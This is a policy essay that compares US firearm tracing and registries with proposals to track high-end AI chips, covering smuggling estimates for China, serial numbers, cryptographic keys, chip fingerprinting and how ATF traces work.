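# Lessons from firearm registries and tracing for tracking AI chips

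## How guns and AI chips are sold, recorded and diverted

High-end AI chips are processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. The best known come from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports. Smugglers have still moved hundreds of thousands of chips past the restrictions. In response, some researchers have proposed giving every chip a number, recording its owner, and updating the record each time the chip changes hands. The United States has tracked firearms in a partly similar way for decades. Makers put a serial number on each gun, licensed shops keep records of their buyers, and police can trace a recovered gun to the person who first bought it.

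Cheng (2024), in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, expected that registering AI chips would probably reduce smuggling immediately if governments enforced the policy worldwide. Researchers have had decades to study how records of individual guns affect illegal supply, so guns offer a way to check this forecast, provided one first separates the several things that "tracking" can mean.

### Diversion, licences, registers and traces

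Diversion is the movement of an item from lawful sale to someone who may not lawfully have it. One form is the "straw purchase", such as when a person with a clean record buys a pistol for a friend whom the law bars from owning one. Another is theft. *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms*, published by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which licenses US gun dealers and runs the national tracing centre, counts more than a million guns reported stolen between 2017 and 2021, over 95 percent of them from private citizens. In a typical case of chip diversion, a company orders servers for a data centre in Southeast Asia and then ships them on to China.

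A licence is permission to sell. US firearms dealers need a federal licence, which requires them to keep sales records and admit inspectors. A register is a central record of who holds each numbered item, and its keeper updates it when an item changes hands. A trace begins when police recover a gun and read its serial number. ATF then follows that gun from the maker through the sellers to its first retail buyer.

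A country can have any of these without the others. The United States traces guns but has no general federal register, because federal law forbids "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions" (quoted in Schlangen 2026, *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete*). Gun businesses keep their own sales records until they close. To trace a pistol, ATF follows the sales from the maker or importer to the wholesaler, the shop and then the customer. In 2023, ATF identified a buyer for about 80 percent of the guns that US police recovered and submitted, according to its *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*. One sizeable exception to the lack of a register is the federal register of machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and some other weapons covered by the National Firearms Act of 1934. It held about 6.06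 million items in May 2019, according to American Rifleman's *Fear and Loading*.

We can learn little about registers from a study of dealer inspections, because the two are separate measures. The success of American tracing also doesn't prove that a central register works, because the US traces guns without one.

Tracing also yields time-to-crime, the measure that most research on gun trafficking uses. It is the time between a gun's last known sale by a licensed dealer and its recovery by police who suspect it was part of a crime. A short interval suggests that the buyer never meant to keep the gun. ATF treats anything under three years as a possible indicator of trafficking, but this is a weak signal because the median in 2023 was 2.9 years, so about half of all traced guns fell below the threshold.

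### The two supply chains

A new gun passes from its maker or importer to a distributor, then to a licensed dealer, and then to the first retail buyer. About 57,000 businesses held an ordinary dealer's licence in 2023. Every business in this chain must keep records, but the records usually end with the first retail sale. If the buyer later sells the gun to a neighbour, federal law doesn't require a record of the sale, though some states do. ATF encourages licensed dealers to process these private sales, with the same record-keeping and background check as for their own sales.

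Because of that gap, a successful trace tends to end at a person who parted with the gun at an unknown time and in an unknown way. Among guns that ATF traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023, the recorded buyer had the gun at recovery in only 13 percent of cases. Somebody else had it in 56 percent, and police knew of no possessor in the rest.

An AI chip's supply chain is longer than a gun's. A designer such as Nvidia has a foundry, typically TSMC in Taiwan, fabricate the chip, and other firms assemble and test it. A server maker such as Supermicro builds the chips into servers, which pass through distributors and resellers to a data centre, often one installing them on behalf of a cloud company that rents out computing power. These are all companies, and no step in the chain quite matches the retail sale at which a gun leaves the hands of licensed and inspected businesses. *Countering AI Chip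 Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, still recommended that BIS require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership.

CNAS thought large-scale smuggling was most likely to take one of two routes out of this chain. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. Sellers in China told reporters that shipments were disguised in simple ways, such as being labelled as tea or toys. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large volumes directly from server makers or chip makers, and send on some of what they bought. The second route is much harder to detect from records, because the company has a real data centre and a legitimate reason to order thousands of chips.

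Diversion can also begin with employees of chip and server makers. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including Supermicro employees, with illegally selling high-end AI servers to Chinese customers, and described a senior manager at Nvidia as the central figure in a scheme involving 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Chips can also change hands through a lease, which doesn't change who owns them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

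### How many chips are smuggled

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the fullest public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same amount. A newer B200 chip counts as about 2.5. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China.

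Epoch estimated the flow of smuggled chips twice, once where they leave the lawful supply chain and once where they reach buyers, because every smuggled chip must pass through both points.

Epoch based its diversion estimate on indictments and press investigations. The cases it lists involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. About 90% of that total comes from two cases, one concerning Supermicro servers and the other concerning imports by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch discounted these figures because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled up the remainder to account for undetected smuggling.

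That scaling rests on an assumed detection rate with a median of about 25 percent. The 90 percent interval is 10 to 80 percent in Epoch's main text but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. Each detected chip represents four smuggled chips at a 25 percent detection rate and ten at 10 percent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch drew on detection rates of about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It assumed a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes the earlier shipments. That reasoning seems fair, but the rate is still a judgement about which crime chip smuggling resembles, and the estimate depends heavily on it. The diversion method gives a median of about 530,000.

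The resale estimate multiplies the number of grey-market vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, consistent with press reports of 70 to 100 distributors, and between roughly 200 and 12,000 chips per vendor per year. It then added chips that buyers import themselves, assuming that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through middlemen. The median is about 700,000 chips, and the interval runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million because the estimate multiplies two wide ranges. The combined figure of 660,000 averages draws from the resale and diversion models, with more weight on diversion. It is close to the higher of the two medians because averaging skewed distributions pushes the median up.

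Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took that figure, counted each chip as one H100-equivalent, and added its own median estimate of 312,000 for 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | no estimate | no estimate |
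| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100-equivalents, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (193,500–1,345,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100-equivalents (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the gap for 2025 arises because Epoch assumed that about half of the chips were the newest and most powerful models, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. The three sets of estimates fall within one another's intervals, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS, Epoch modelled the resale half of its estimate on CNAS, and all three draw on the same newspaper investigations. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. News of the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

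Customs statistics give partial evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics from two countries often disagree for other reasons, so the gap supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Shipment records that name the chips show far less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia over three years, worth a total of about $13.4 million.

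### Why anyone thought of guns

In *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, Cullen (2022) asked for historical cases that could guide what the post called stock and flow accounting of compute. Under such a system, people would have to declare to regulators, accurately and in real time, who possesses which numbered chips, and undeclared transfers would be penalised. The initial list of cases included firearms, nuclear material, some financial instruments, cars and real estate. An ideal precedent would have many of five traits: the item is a physical object, it is economically important, it is dual-use (with both civilian and military or harmful applications), its current owner and any transfer must be registered, and people who fail to register are penalised. Readers who replied to the post added controlled medicines, aircraft and ship hulls, among other things.

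Like AI chips, American guns are physical, dual-use goods sold by an established industry, though the gun industry is small compared with the chip industry. The comparison is weaker on registration, because federal law requires the current owner to be registered only for the class of weapons that includes machine guns and silencers. Evidence on full registers therefore has to come from that class, individual states or other countries.

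Later proposals mostly use other models. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* cites nuclear material, company shares and cars. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to the tracking of satellite ownership. These comparisons are somewhat flattering, because few people make a living by buying reactor fuel under a false name. People evade gun records for profit every day, and ATF publishes a good deal about how they do it. Guns are probably a better guide to how a tracking system behaves when people can profit from evading it.

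### Where chips differ from guns

The plainest difference between guns and advanced AI chips is who can make them. From 2016 to 2023, 187 corporate groups reported making pistols in the United States, according to ATF's *Firearm Commerce Updates and New Analysis*. A person with parts and a few tools can also make one at home. Such privately made guns accounted for 4 percent of the crime guns recovered and traced between 2017 and 2023, according to ATF figures cited in *The Supply Side of Violence*, by the gun-control group Everytown. Advanced chips come from fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide, by Asterisk's 2023 count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that building a factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art would be very difficult. A chip register could therefore record every new advanced chip as it leaves the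 factory, while no gun register can record every new gun.

A register of AI chips would also have fewer items to list than one of guns. American civilians hold 506 million firearms, according to an industry estimate in American Rifleman's *Firearm Ownership Reaches New Record*, and makers and importers added more than 15 million in 2023 alone. Chip makers produce millions of AI chips a year, and chips age faster than guns. CSET's *AI and Compute* used a conventional lifespan of three years for chips in data centres, while the median revolver that ATF traced in 2022 and 2023 had left the shop almost nine years before. Three years looks too short for smuggled chips, since Epoch's cases from 2024 include the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020. Even so, a register that began with new chips would cover most of the computing power that matters within several years, while one that began with new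 guns would take generations to cover most guns. Because chips age quickly, an investigation that takes four years may recover chips that nobody wants any more.

Leading AI chips sold for $10,000 to $40,000 each in 2023, against several hundred dollars for an ordinary handgun, so a check that would be far too expensive for each pistol would add little to the cost of each chip. But the high price also funds more capable smugglers. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can resell at one and a half to two times the maker's price, and CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual budget for export enforcement.

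Most gun buyers are private individuals with privacy interests, while chip buyers are mostly companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI data, so a regulator could cover most of the stock by dealing with five well-known firms. But diversion happens mainly among resellers and small cloud companies, which is why *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them remote access instead.

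An owner can also keep a working gun in a drawer indefinitely, but chips need electricity, cooling and, for large training runs, fast connections to thousands of other chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) equates one megawatt of data-centre power with about 1,000 H100s. The smuggled chips in Epoch's median estimate would therefore draw about 660 megawatts, or somewhat less if many are newer and more efficient. That load would be hard to hide in one building, but the chips are spread across many buildings in China.

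Gun tracing depends on police who treat a gun as evidence of a crime, and this may be the most awkward difference between tracing guns and tracking chips. An American trace begins when a police officer recovers a gun and submits its serial number. Tracing can also work across borders. Between 2019 and 2023, authorities in 65 foreign countries recovered 20,072 crime guns that ATF traced to legal US exports. But selling an export-controlled chip inside China is not illegal there, as Epoch AI notes. *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation by the hardware site GamersNexus, describes the black market as "just a market", with middlemen and repair shops. Chinese police have no reason to seize the chips or report their serial numbers to US authorities, so a chip-tracking system needs some substitute for police recoveries.

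### What would count as evidence

Much of the research on gun laws measures deaths, but only the laws' effect on diversion is relevant to AI chips. A law can change one without changing the other. A licence requirement could lower homicide by making an angry buyer wait and calm down, with no effect on traffickers, and chips have no equivalent of that buyer. A crackdown on crooked dealers could reduce the flow of new guns to criminals while homicide stays level, because criminals can still use older guns.

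To test whether a change in the law reduced gun trafficking, researchers can check whether fewer crime guns have a short time-to-crime, fewer are found with someone other than the buyer, or fewer come from states with looser rules into states with stricter ones. ATF treats all three patterns as signs of trafficking, but warns that traced guns are not a random sample of the guns criminals use. These measures also change for unrelated reasons, so it helps a great deal to compare the results with places that did not change their law. For example, median time-to-crime fell to its lowest point, 2.1 years, in 2021, when US gun manufacture peaked. When more of the guns in circulation are new, time-to-crime will be shorter even if traffickers do nothing different. Researchers also need to check whether trafficking stopped or moved to another shop or state.

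For chips, the corresponding measures might be the price premium in the Chinese grey market, the gap between two countries' customs records, or the share of exported chips that inspectors find where the buyer said they would be. The number of prosecutions is a poor measure because better tracking should raise it at first. Headline estimates of smuggling are also of limited use because they are so uncertain. If a new register had halved smuggling from the start, Epoch's median estimate would have been 330,000 instead of 660,000, and both numbers lie inside its published interval.

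## Serial numbers and other ways to identify an item

A sales record is useful only if someone can later match it to the item sold. Federal gun rules rely on a serial number cut into one particular part. AI hardware carries several identifiers, some on stickers and some inside the chip, and they differ considerably in what they prove.

### What a gun's serial number identifies

An owner can change a gun's barrel or stock, so one part has to count as the gun. The rules use the frame or receiver, the body that houses the firing mechanism. ATF's *Identification of firearms and armor piercing ammunition by licensed manufacturers* requires the licensed maker or importer to engrave, cast or stamp a serial number there, at least 0.003 inches deep and in characters at least a sixteenth of an inch high. A maker must mark an ordinary gun within seven days of finishing it, or before the gun leaves its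 possession if that comes sooner. For machine guns and the other weapons in the federal registry, the deadline is the end of the next business day.

If a frame comes in several pieces, nobody may replace the numbered piece unless the original maker puts the same number on the new piece and destroys the old one.

A gun's serial number has to be unique only among the guns that one licensee has marked. Two companies can each sell a pistol numbered 10452, so police also need to know who made it. The rule requires the company's name on the frame, along with either its city and state or a shortened licence number at the front of the serial number. If an importer receives two foreign guns with the same number, it may add letters or digits to tell them apart.

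A trace depends on having the correct maker and serial number, because ATF starts by asking the maker or importer where that gun went. Without a number, ATF can't specify which gun it is asking about. If an officer misreads a B as an 8, the trace may fail or lead to the buyer of a different gun. If two guns from one maker share a number, the records lead to two buyers and can't show which one bought the recovered gun. Identifying the wrong buyer is probably worse than a failed trace, because investigators may not notice the mistake.

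In AI hardware, the natural counterpart of a gun's frame is the processor, since that is the part export controls are meant to track. A server is more like the rest of the gun. Someone can move the processors to another machine, and a record that lists only the server's serial number will then identify a server that no longer contains them.

### Guns without a usable number

Removing a gun's serial number makes it harder to trace the gun to its original buyer, but whoever is caught with it risks prosecution. As ATF (2013) noted in a ruling on markings, it is illegal to possess a gun with a removed or altered serial number. Forensic laboratories can also sometimes recover the number by polishing and etching the surface, because stamping deforms the metal beneath the visible characters. Making it illegal to possess chips with removed or altered serial numbers would deter a cloud company in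 a country that enforced the law, but it would do little about chips that had already reached China.

Other guns never had a serial number. Hobbyists and criminals make them at home from kits, unfinished frames or 3D-printed parts, and Americans usually call them "ghost guns". Police recovered and reported 92,702 suspected privately made guns between 2017 and 2023, according to the Justice Department. More than half of those recoveries, 54,722, came in 2022 and 2023, according to ATF figures quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. By ATF's count, annual recoveries rose by almost 1,600 percent over the whole period. ATF attributed the recent rise partly to people making more of these guns and partly to developments in policing, so the growth in recoveries probably overstates the growth in the number of these guns.

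Privately made firearms (PMFs) are still a small share of traced guns. Everytown put the share at 4 percent for 2017 to 2023. Weingarten (2025), in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, published by a gun-rights group, calculated 3.2 percent for the same years from ATF's totals, with the share rising to 5.4 percent in 2023. The two calculations may use different sets of traces. In both, "traced" means only that police submitted the gun for tracing, since a gun with no serial number and no sales record can't lead to a buyer.

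Who uses privately made guns matters more than their share. The records didn't cover these guns, so people who wanted to avoid the records used them. ATF had not previously considered them a reliable source of supply for traffickers, but they were among the ten most common channels in its survey of trafficking investigations opened between 2017 and 2021.

ATF responded in 2022 with a rule that treats many kits and partly finished frames as firearms, so companies that sell them need a licence, must put serial numbers on them and must run background checks on buyers. A licensed business that takes in a finished homemade gun must also number it within seven days, or before passing it on if that is sooner, using its own licence number as a prefix. Dealers who already had such guns in stock when the rule took effect in August 2022 got up to 60 days to mark them. Only licensees have to mark homemade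 guns, so a gun that never passes through a licensed business can stay unnumbered.

This rule is still being challenged in court, and ATF may change it. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two, but decided only that ATF had the authority to issue it. On 17 August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that the rule violates the Second Amendment and is unconstitutionally vague, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). The judge blocked enforcement only against one manufacturer, Defense Distributed, and against members of the Second Amendment Foundation for some of that company's products, leaving the rule in force for everyone else. According to ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated in May 2026, the agency was still reviewing the rule and planned to publish a proposal if it found that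 changes were needed.

The rule was in force for only part of 2022 and 2023, and it could not put serial numbers on guns that people had already built and kept. The high number of recoveries in those years therefore does not prove that the rule failed.

Much of the dispute is about when a piece of metal or plastic counts as a gun. A chip rule would need a similar definition, because a processor is first a bare piece of silicon, then a packaged chip, then a module on a circuit board. If only finished servers needed serial numbers, a smuggler could buy unnumbered modules instead.

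### Cartridge cases as a second identity

When a gun fires, the firing pin and the surrounding metal press small scratches and dents into the cartridge case, and these marks differ from gun to gun. Examiners can compare cartridge cases from two shootings and judge whether the same gun fired both, even if it has no serial number.

ATF runs the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network, which holds images of cartridge cases from crime scenes and from test-firings of recovered guns. The number of cases in the network rose by 103 percent between 2017 and 2021, according to ATF. Investigators use the network to date a gun's first known shooting. For pistols linked to a shooting, the median time from the last known retail sale to the first shooting was 851 days. That is 238 days shorter than the median time-to-crime for pistols, which is measured from the sale to recovery by police. Some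 guns therefore reach criminals well before police recover them, which time-to-crime alone does not show.

The network links shootings to each other and to recovered guns, but a match between two cartridge cases doesn't identify the gun's buyer. That would require a sample collected from each gun before its sale. Maryland tried this from 2000, when it began requiring manufacturers to supply a test-fired cartridge case with each new handgun. The state ended the programme in 2015, after spending several million dollars and collecting hundreds of thousands of cases that produced hardly any useful leads.

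Police who have a cartridge case from an unknown gun must search the entire database, so every new sale adds another possible lookalike. If the gun was bought in another state, the database won't contain it. The marks a gun leaves can also change as it wears, or when its owner replaces parts or uses different ammunition.

### Labels, numbers and keys on AI hardware

A typical AI server offers an inspector at least four kinds of identity.

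| Identifier | Who can read it | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a box or server | Anyone in the room | Somebody attached this label |
| Server serial number | Anyone in the room, or software that manages the server | At most, which server this is, but not which chips are inside |
| Identifier stored in the chip | Software running on the server | Which chip this is, provided the software is honest |
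| Signature made with a key in the chip | Anyone, at any distance, who has the matching public key | The device that answered holds that chip's key |

The top two identifiers are the easiest to check and to fake. In *DeepSeek*, his April 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Gregory Allen quoted a December 2024 investigation by the news outlet The Information. It found that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China and attached them to other servers.

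Prosecutors have since described something similar on a much larger scale. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announces a March 2026 indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two others. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, ostensibly for itself. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, and the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be, including some in a warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly put labels and serial-number stickers on replicas. These are allegations, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026).

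If the account is right, the copied numbers made it look as if the original servers had never moved, whereas a gun with its number filed off looks suspicious. A register could catch the duplicate if both servers were reported to it, but the people holding the original in China have no reason to report it.

Switching the machines on would expose a non-working replica. An inspector could also run a calculation that reveals what kind of chip is inside. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes how different models of GPU, the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI, produce slightly different rounding errors in the same arithmetic, partly because they add numbers in a different order. The errors are stable enough to identify the model but don't distinguish between chips of the same model, so the test wouldn't catch a smuggler who borrowed real servers of the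 right type for the day.

An inspector could tell individual chips apart by using software on the server to read the identifier stored in each one. This would reveal a swapped sticker, but the owner controls the server and can alter the software to report whatever number the inspector expects.

A cryptographic key removes the need to trust the owner's software. The maker puts a secret number, the private key, into the chip at the factory and keeps a matching public key. To check the chip, a verifier sends it a random message. The chip combines the message with its private key to produce a signature, and the verifier uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from that private key. Each check uses a new message, so a cheat can't reuse a recorded signature.

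Chip companies already use keys in this way to prove where a product came from. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the German chip maker Infineon describes looking at location tracking in 2020, with secure rooms for final programming and testing, which would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Infineon instead installs a key at the factory that lets customers check that the chip is genuine without following its paper trail. A few extra dollars would matter much less on an AI chip.

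A signature shows that whatever answered has the key, but not who owns the chip or where it is. (Timing the reply can limit how far away the chip is, as a later section explains.) The key also has to stay secret. Nvidia's current signing system keeps keys on the chip, but Nvidia did not design it to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the hardware in a laboratory, as Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Someone who extracted a key could use a decoy to answer the checks while the real chip went elsewhere. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight warns in *Semiconductor Engineering* that identifiers taken from a retired chip could also give another chip a false history. A register would therefore need to cancel the keys of scrapped chips so that smugglers could not buy the scrap and reuse its identities.

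Extracting a key from a chip is much harder than printing a sticker, and a smuggler with thousands of chips would have to do it for each chip unless the keys shared a weakness. Even if determined attackers can beat them, keys would have defeated the deceptions that prosecutors and journalists have described so far.

### Fingerprinting individual chips

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips without a stored key, by using a program to measure the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists a family of such techniques, called physical unclonable functions, as a possible basis for a chip registry, but notes that their security and feasibility need more research.

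Tee and Happel's program makes many of a GPU's processing units try to add one to a shared counter at nearly the same time, and records the order in which they succeed. That order varies from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint. The verifier sends a number, called a seed, which determines which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait before starting. A different seed produces a different fingerprint, so the owner can't save one answer and replay it for every seed. The maker would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before sale, and a trusted server would later request one of them again.

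The fingerprinting test used 24 Nvidia H200s rented from a cloud provider. Each chip ran two seeds ten times each, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the reference and two as the test. A single test run matched the correct chip 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100. In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

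That is a good result for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a tiny sample compared with the millions a register would cover. The interval doesn't exclude an error rate of 1.5 percent, which would mean 15,000 false alarms for every million chips checked. Repeating the check would clear many of these if the errors come from random noise, but not if a chip's fingerprint drifts with age or temperature. Tee and Happel have yet to test the effects of age and temperature, or whether fingerprints survive transport.

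Security is the bigger gap, because the scheme fails if an owner can predict a chip's answer without having the chip, and nobody has shown that this is impossible. The verifier also wants to use the response time to limit how far away the chip can be, but each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who found a way to run the program just 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal moving at two-thirds of the speed of light to reach a place 2,900 kilometres away and return. Tee and Happel suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that a smuggler who had beaten the known ones couldn't be sure of passing the next check.

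Maryland's collection of cartridge cases is a warning here, since both schemes collect a physical sample before sale and depend on recognising it years later. Chips have a large advantage because the verifier normally knows which chip is supposed to answer and only has to compare the reply with that chip's record, whereas Maryland's police had to search for an unknown gun among all the others. The verifier can also request another reply at any time, while a gun provides a new sample only when somebody fires it. However, few gun owners try to disguise the marks on their cartridge cases, and a company hiding several hundred million dollars' worth of servers could afford to hire engineers to try to defeat the check.

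### What corresponds to an unnumbered gun

Few people could build an advanced AI chip at home, so ghost guns have no exact counterpart among AI chips. But a register of newly exported American chips would not cover several kinds of hardware.

Huawei designs the best-known line of Chinese-made AI chips, Ascend, and the Chinese foundry SMIC manufactures it. In 2025 Allen reported that SMIC expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month on the relevant production line by the end of that year. Using them all for Ascend would yield millions of chips a year, though Allen thought this unlikely because Huawei also needed the capacity for phones and other products. Chinese developers had made little use of domestic chips for their leading models by then; CNAS (2025) counted two out of 22 notable models. Chinese chips presumably have serial numbers, but American officials have no access to the sales records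 behind them, and selling them in China isn't diversion. They matter to a tracking system mainly because a buyer who can get enough of them has less reason to smuggle export-controlled chips.

Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Serial numbers on those chips would not have stopped this, because TSMC's records would have identified each chip correctly but listed a front company as the buyer.

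Gaming cards are a closer match to the homemade gun. Shops sell them to anyone, and workshops in China refit some of them with extra memory for AI work. The refit can involve moving the processor to a new circuit board, after which the serial number on the original board no longer identifies the processor. A rule that covered only data-centre chips would miss these cards, much as the older gun rules missed kits. Covering them would bring in a very large number of ordinary buyers, even though the cards are less useful than data-centre chips for the largest training runs.

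The largest group is probably the chips that China already has, many of which arrived legally. After the first export controls in October 2022, Nvidia permanently slowed the connections on its A100 chip by blowing tiny fuses in it, and sold this version in China as the A800. It also sold a slowed H100 there, the H800. The United States didn't block these models until October 2023. Allen notes that Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year between, though not all of that was for AI chips. CSIS cites an estimate that over a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets. This is hard to reconcile with Allen's account, in which buyers could get such chips openly for a year, and the estimate may mix legal sales with smuggling. To tell the two apart, a register would need to record each chip's exact model and date of sale, since an A800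 in Shanghai may be legal when an A100 is not.

Under the gun rules, old unnumbered items are marked when they next reach a licensed business. A chip register could similarly enrol older chips when their owners send them to the maker for repair or resell them through an authorised dealer. This would work for a cloud company in Malaysia that wants to keep its warranty, but the owner of a smuggled chip could avoid enrolment by using an independent repair shop. Older models also have fewer identifying features to enrol. The A100 predates the signing system that Nvidia built into the H100, and a fingerprint is trustworthy only if someone reliable took the first measurement with the chip in hand.

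## Trace requests and what they reveal

Police can identify a gun by its serial number, but the number doesn't show who bought it. To find the buyer, ATF asks the businesses that made and sold the gun, one after another, until it reaches a retail sale.

### From the police to the first buyer

Suppose police in Atlanta seize a pistol from a man who is legally barred from having one. An officer sends the gun's maker, model, calibre and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center, usually through a website called eTrace. The request also states where police recovered the gun, the suspected offence and the name of the man who had it. The centre may trace a gun only for a genuine criminal investigation.

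The centre's staff first check the gun's description, because police initially misidentify about 30 percent of guns, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023). Staff can correct most of these errors. They then compare the gun with records ATF already holds, since a match can lead straight to a buyer. These records include reports of thefts from dealers, reports of customers who bought several handguns within a few days, and the files of dealers who have closed.

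If nothing matches, the centre asks the maker (or the importer, for a foreign gun) which wholesaler received the pistol. It then asks the wholesaler which shop received it, and the shop which customer bought it. The shop looks up the sale in its log of guns acquired and sold, then finds the federal form that the customer filled in at the counter. Each business has 24 hours to reply. If a business ignores the deadline, ATF can demand its last three years of records and monthly updates after that, but as of 2023 it had not done so since 2002.

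Many large makers, importers and wholesalers let ATF's National Tracing Center query their electronic sales records directly, without a phone call. It did so more than 310,000 times in 2021. The *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that the centre can search only by serial number and that the data stays with the company. According to ATF, a routine trace takes seven to ten days on average, while an urgent one can take hours.

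A business that closes has to send its sales records to ATF within 30 days. In 2021 the centre received 65 million pages of them and ended the year with a backlog of 47 million. Staff scan the pages and search the images when a trace leads to a closed shop. The centre used closed dealers' records to complete 46 percent of all the requests it received in 2022 and 2023, and it would have lost those results without the duty to hand over old files.

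### Where the trail ends

Because federal law doesn't require records of private sales, a trace normally stops at the first retail sale. Cook and Braga's *Comprehensive Firearms Tracing* (2001) cites survey evidence that people get 30 to 40 percent of guns from someone other than a licensed dealer. For an especially important crime, agents may interview the first buyer, ask who got the gun next, and do the same with each later owner. They rarely do this because it is slow and expensive.

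A trace can sometimes get further when a dealer resells a used gun, because the dealer has to record the new sale. ATF collects the serial numbers of some of these guns, and it used that information to complete almost 6 percent of traces in 2021. Massachusetts also requires owners to report private sales to the state, but such a rule helps tracing only to the extent that people obey it and officials enforce it. *The Underground Gun Market* (Braga 2017) reports that police had no ready access to important transaction data for nearly 63 percent of guns first sold in the state and later recovered in Boston.

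### How often a trace succeeds

ATF publishes several success rates, and they count different things.

| Figure | What ATF counted |
|---|---|
| 654,064 requests in 2023 | Every request that arrived that year, whenever police recovered the gun |
| Buyer found for 79.8 percent | Guns recovered in the United States in 2023 and submitted for tracing |
| 46 percent completed from closed dealers' records | All requests that arrived in 2022 and 2023 |
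| Roughly 75 percent produce a lead | More than 600,000 requests a year, in a statement from October 2026 |

Traces now find a buyer much more often than they used to. Cook and Braga calculated that only 54 percent of the guns American agencies submitted in 1999 were traced to a buyer. The failures had four main causes, roughly equal in size: guns too old for the record-keeping rules, problems with serial numbers, mistakes on the request form, and problems with dealers' records. Guns made before 1968 have since become rarer, and eTrace catches many mistakes as officers type. Between 2000 and 2021, the centre found a buyer for only 28 percent of guns with a removed or altered serial number.

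For its 2023 report on the centre, ATF counted a trace as complete once it had confirmed the gun's maker or importer, even if it never found a buyer. By that definition, it completed 84 percent of requests in 2021.

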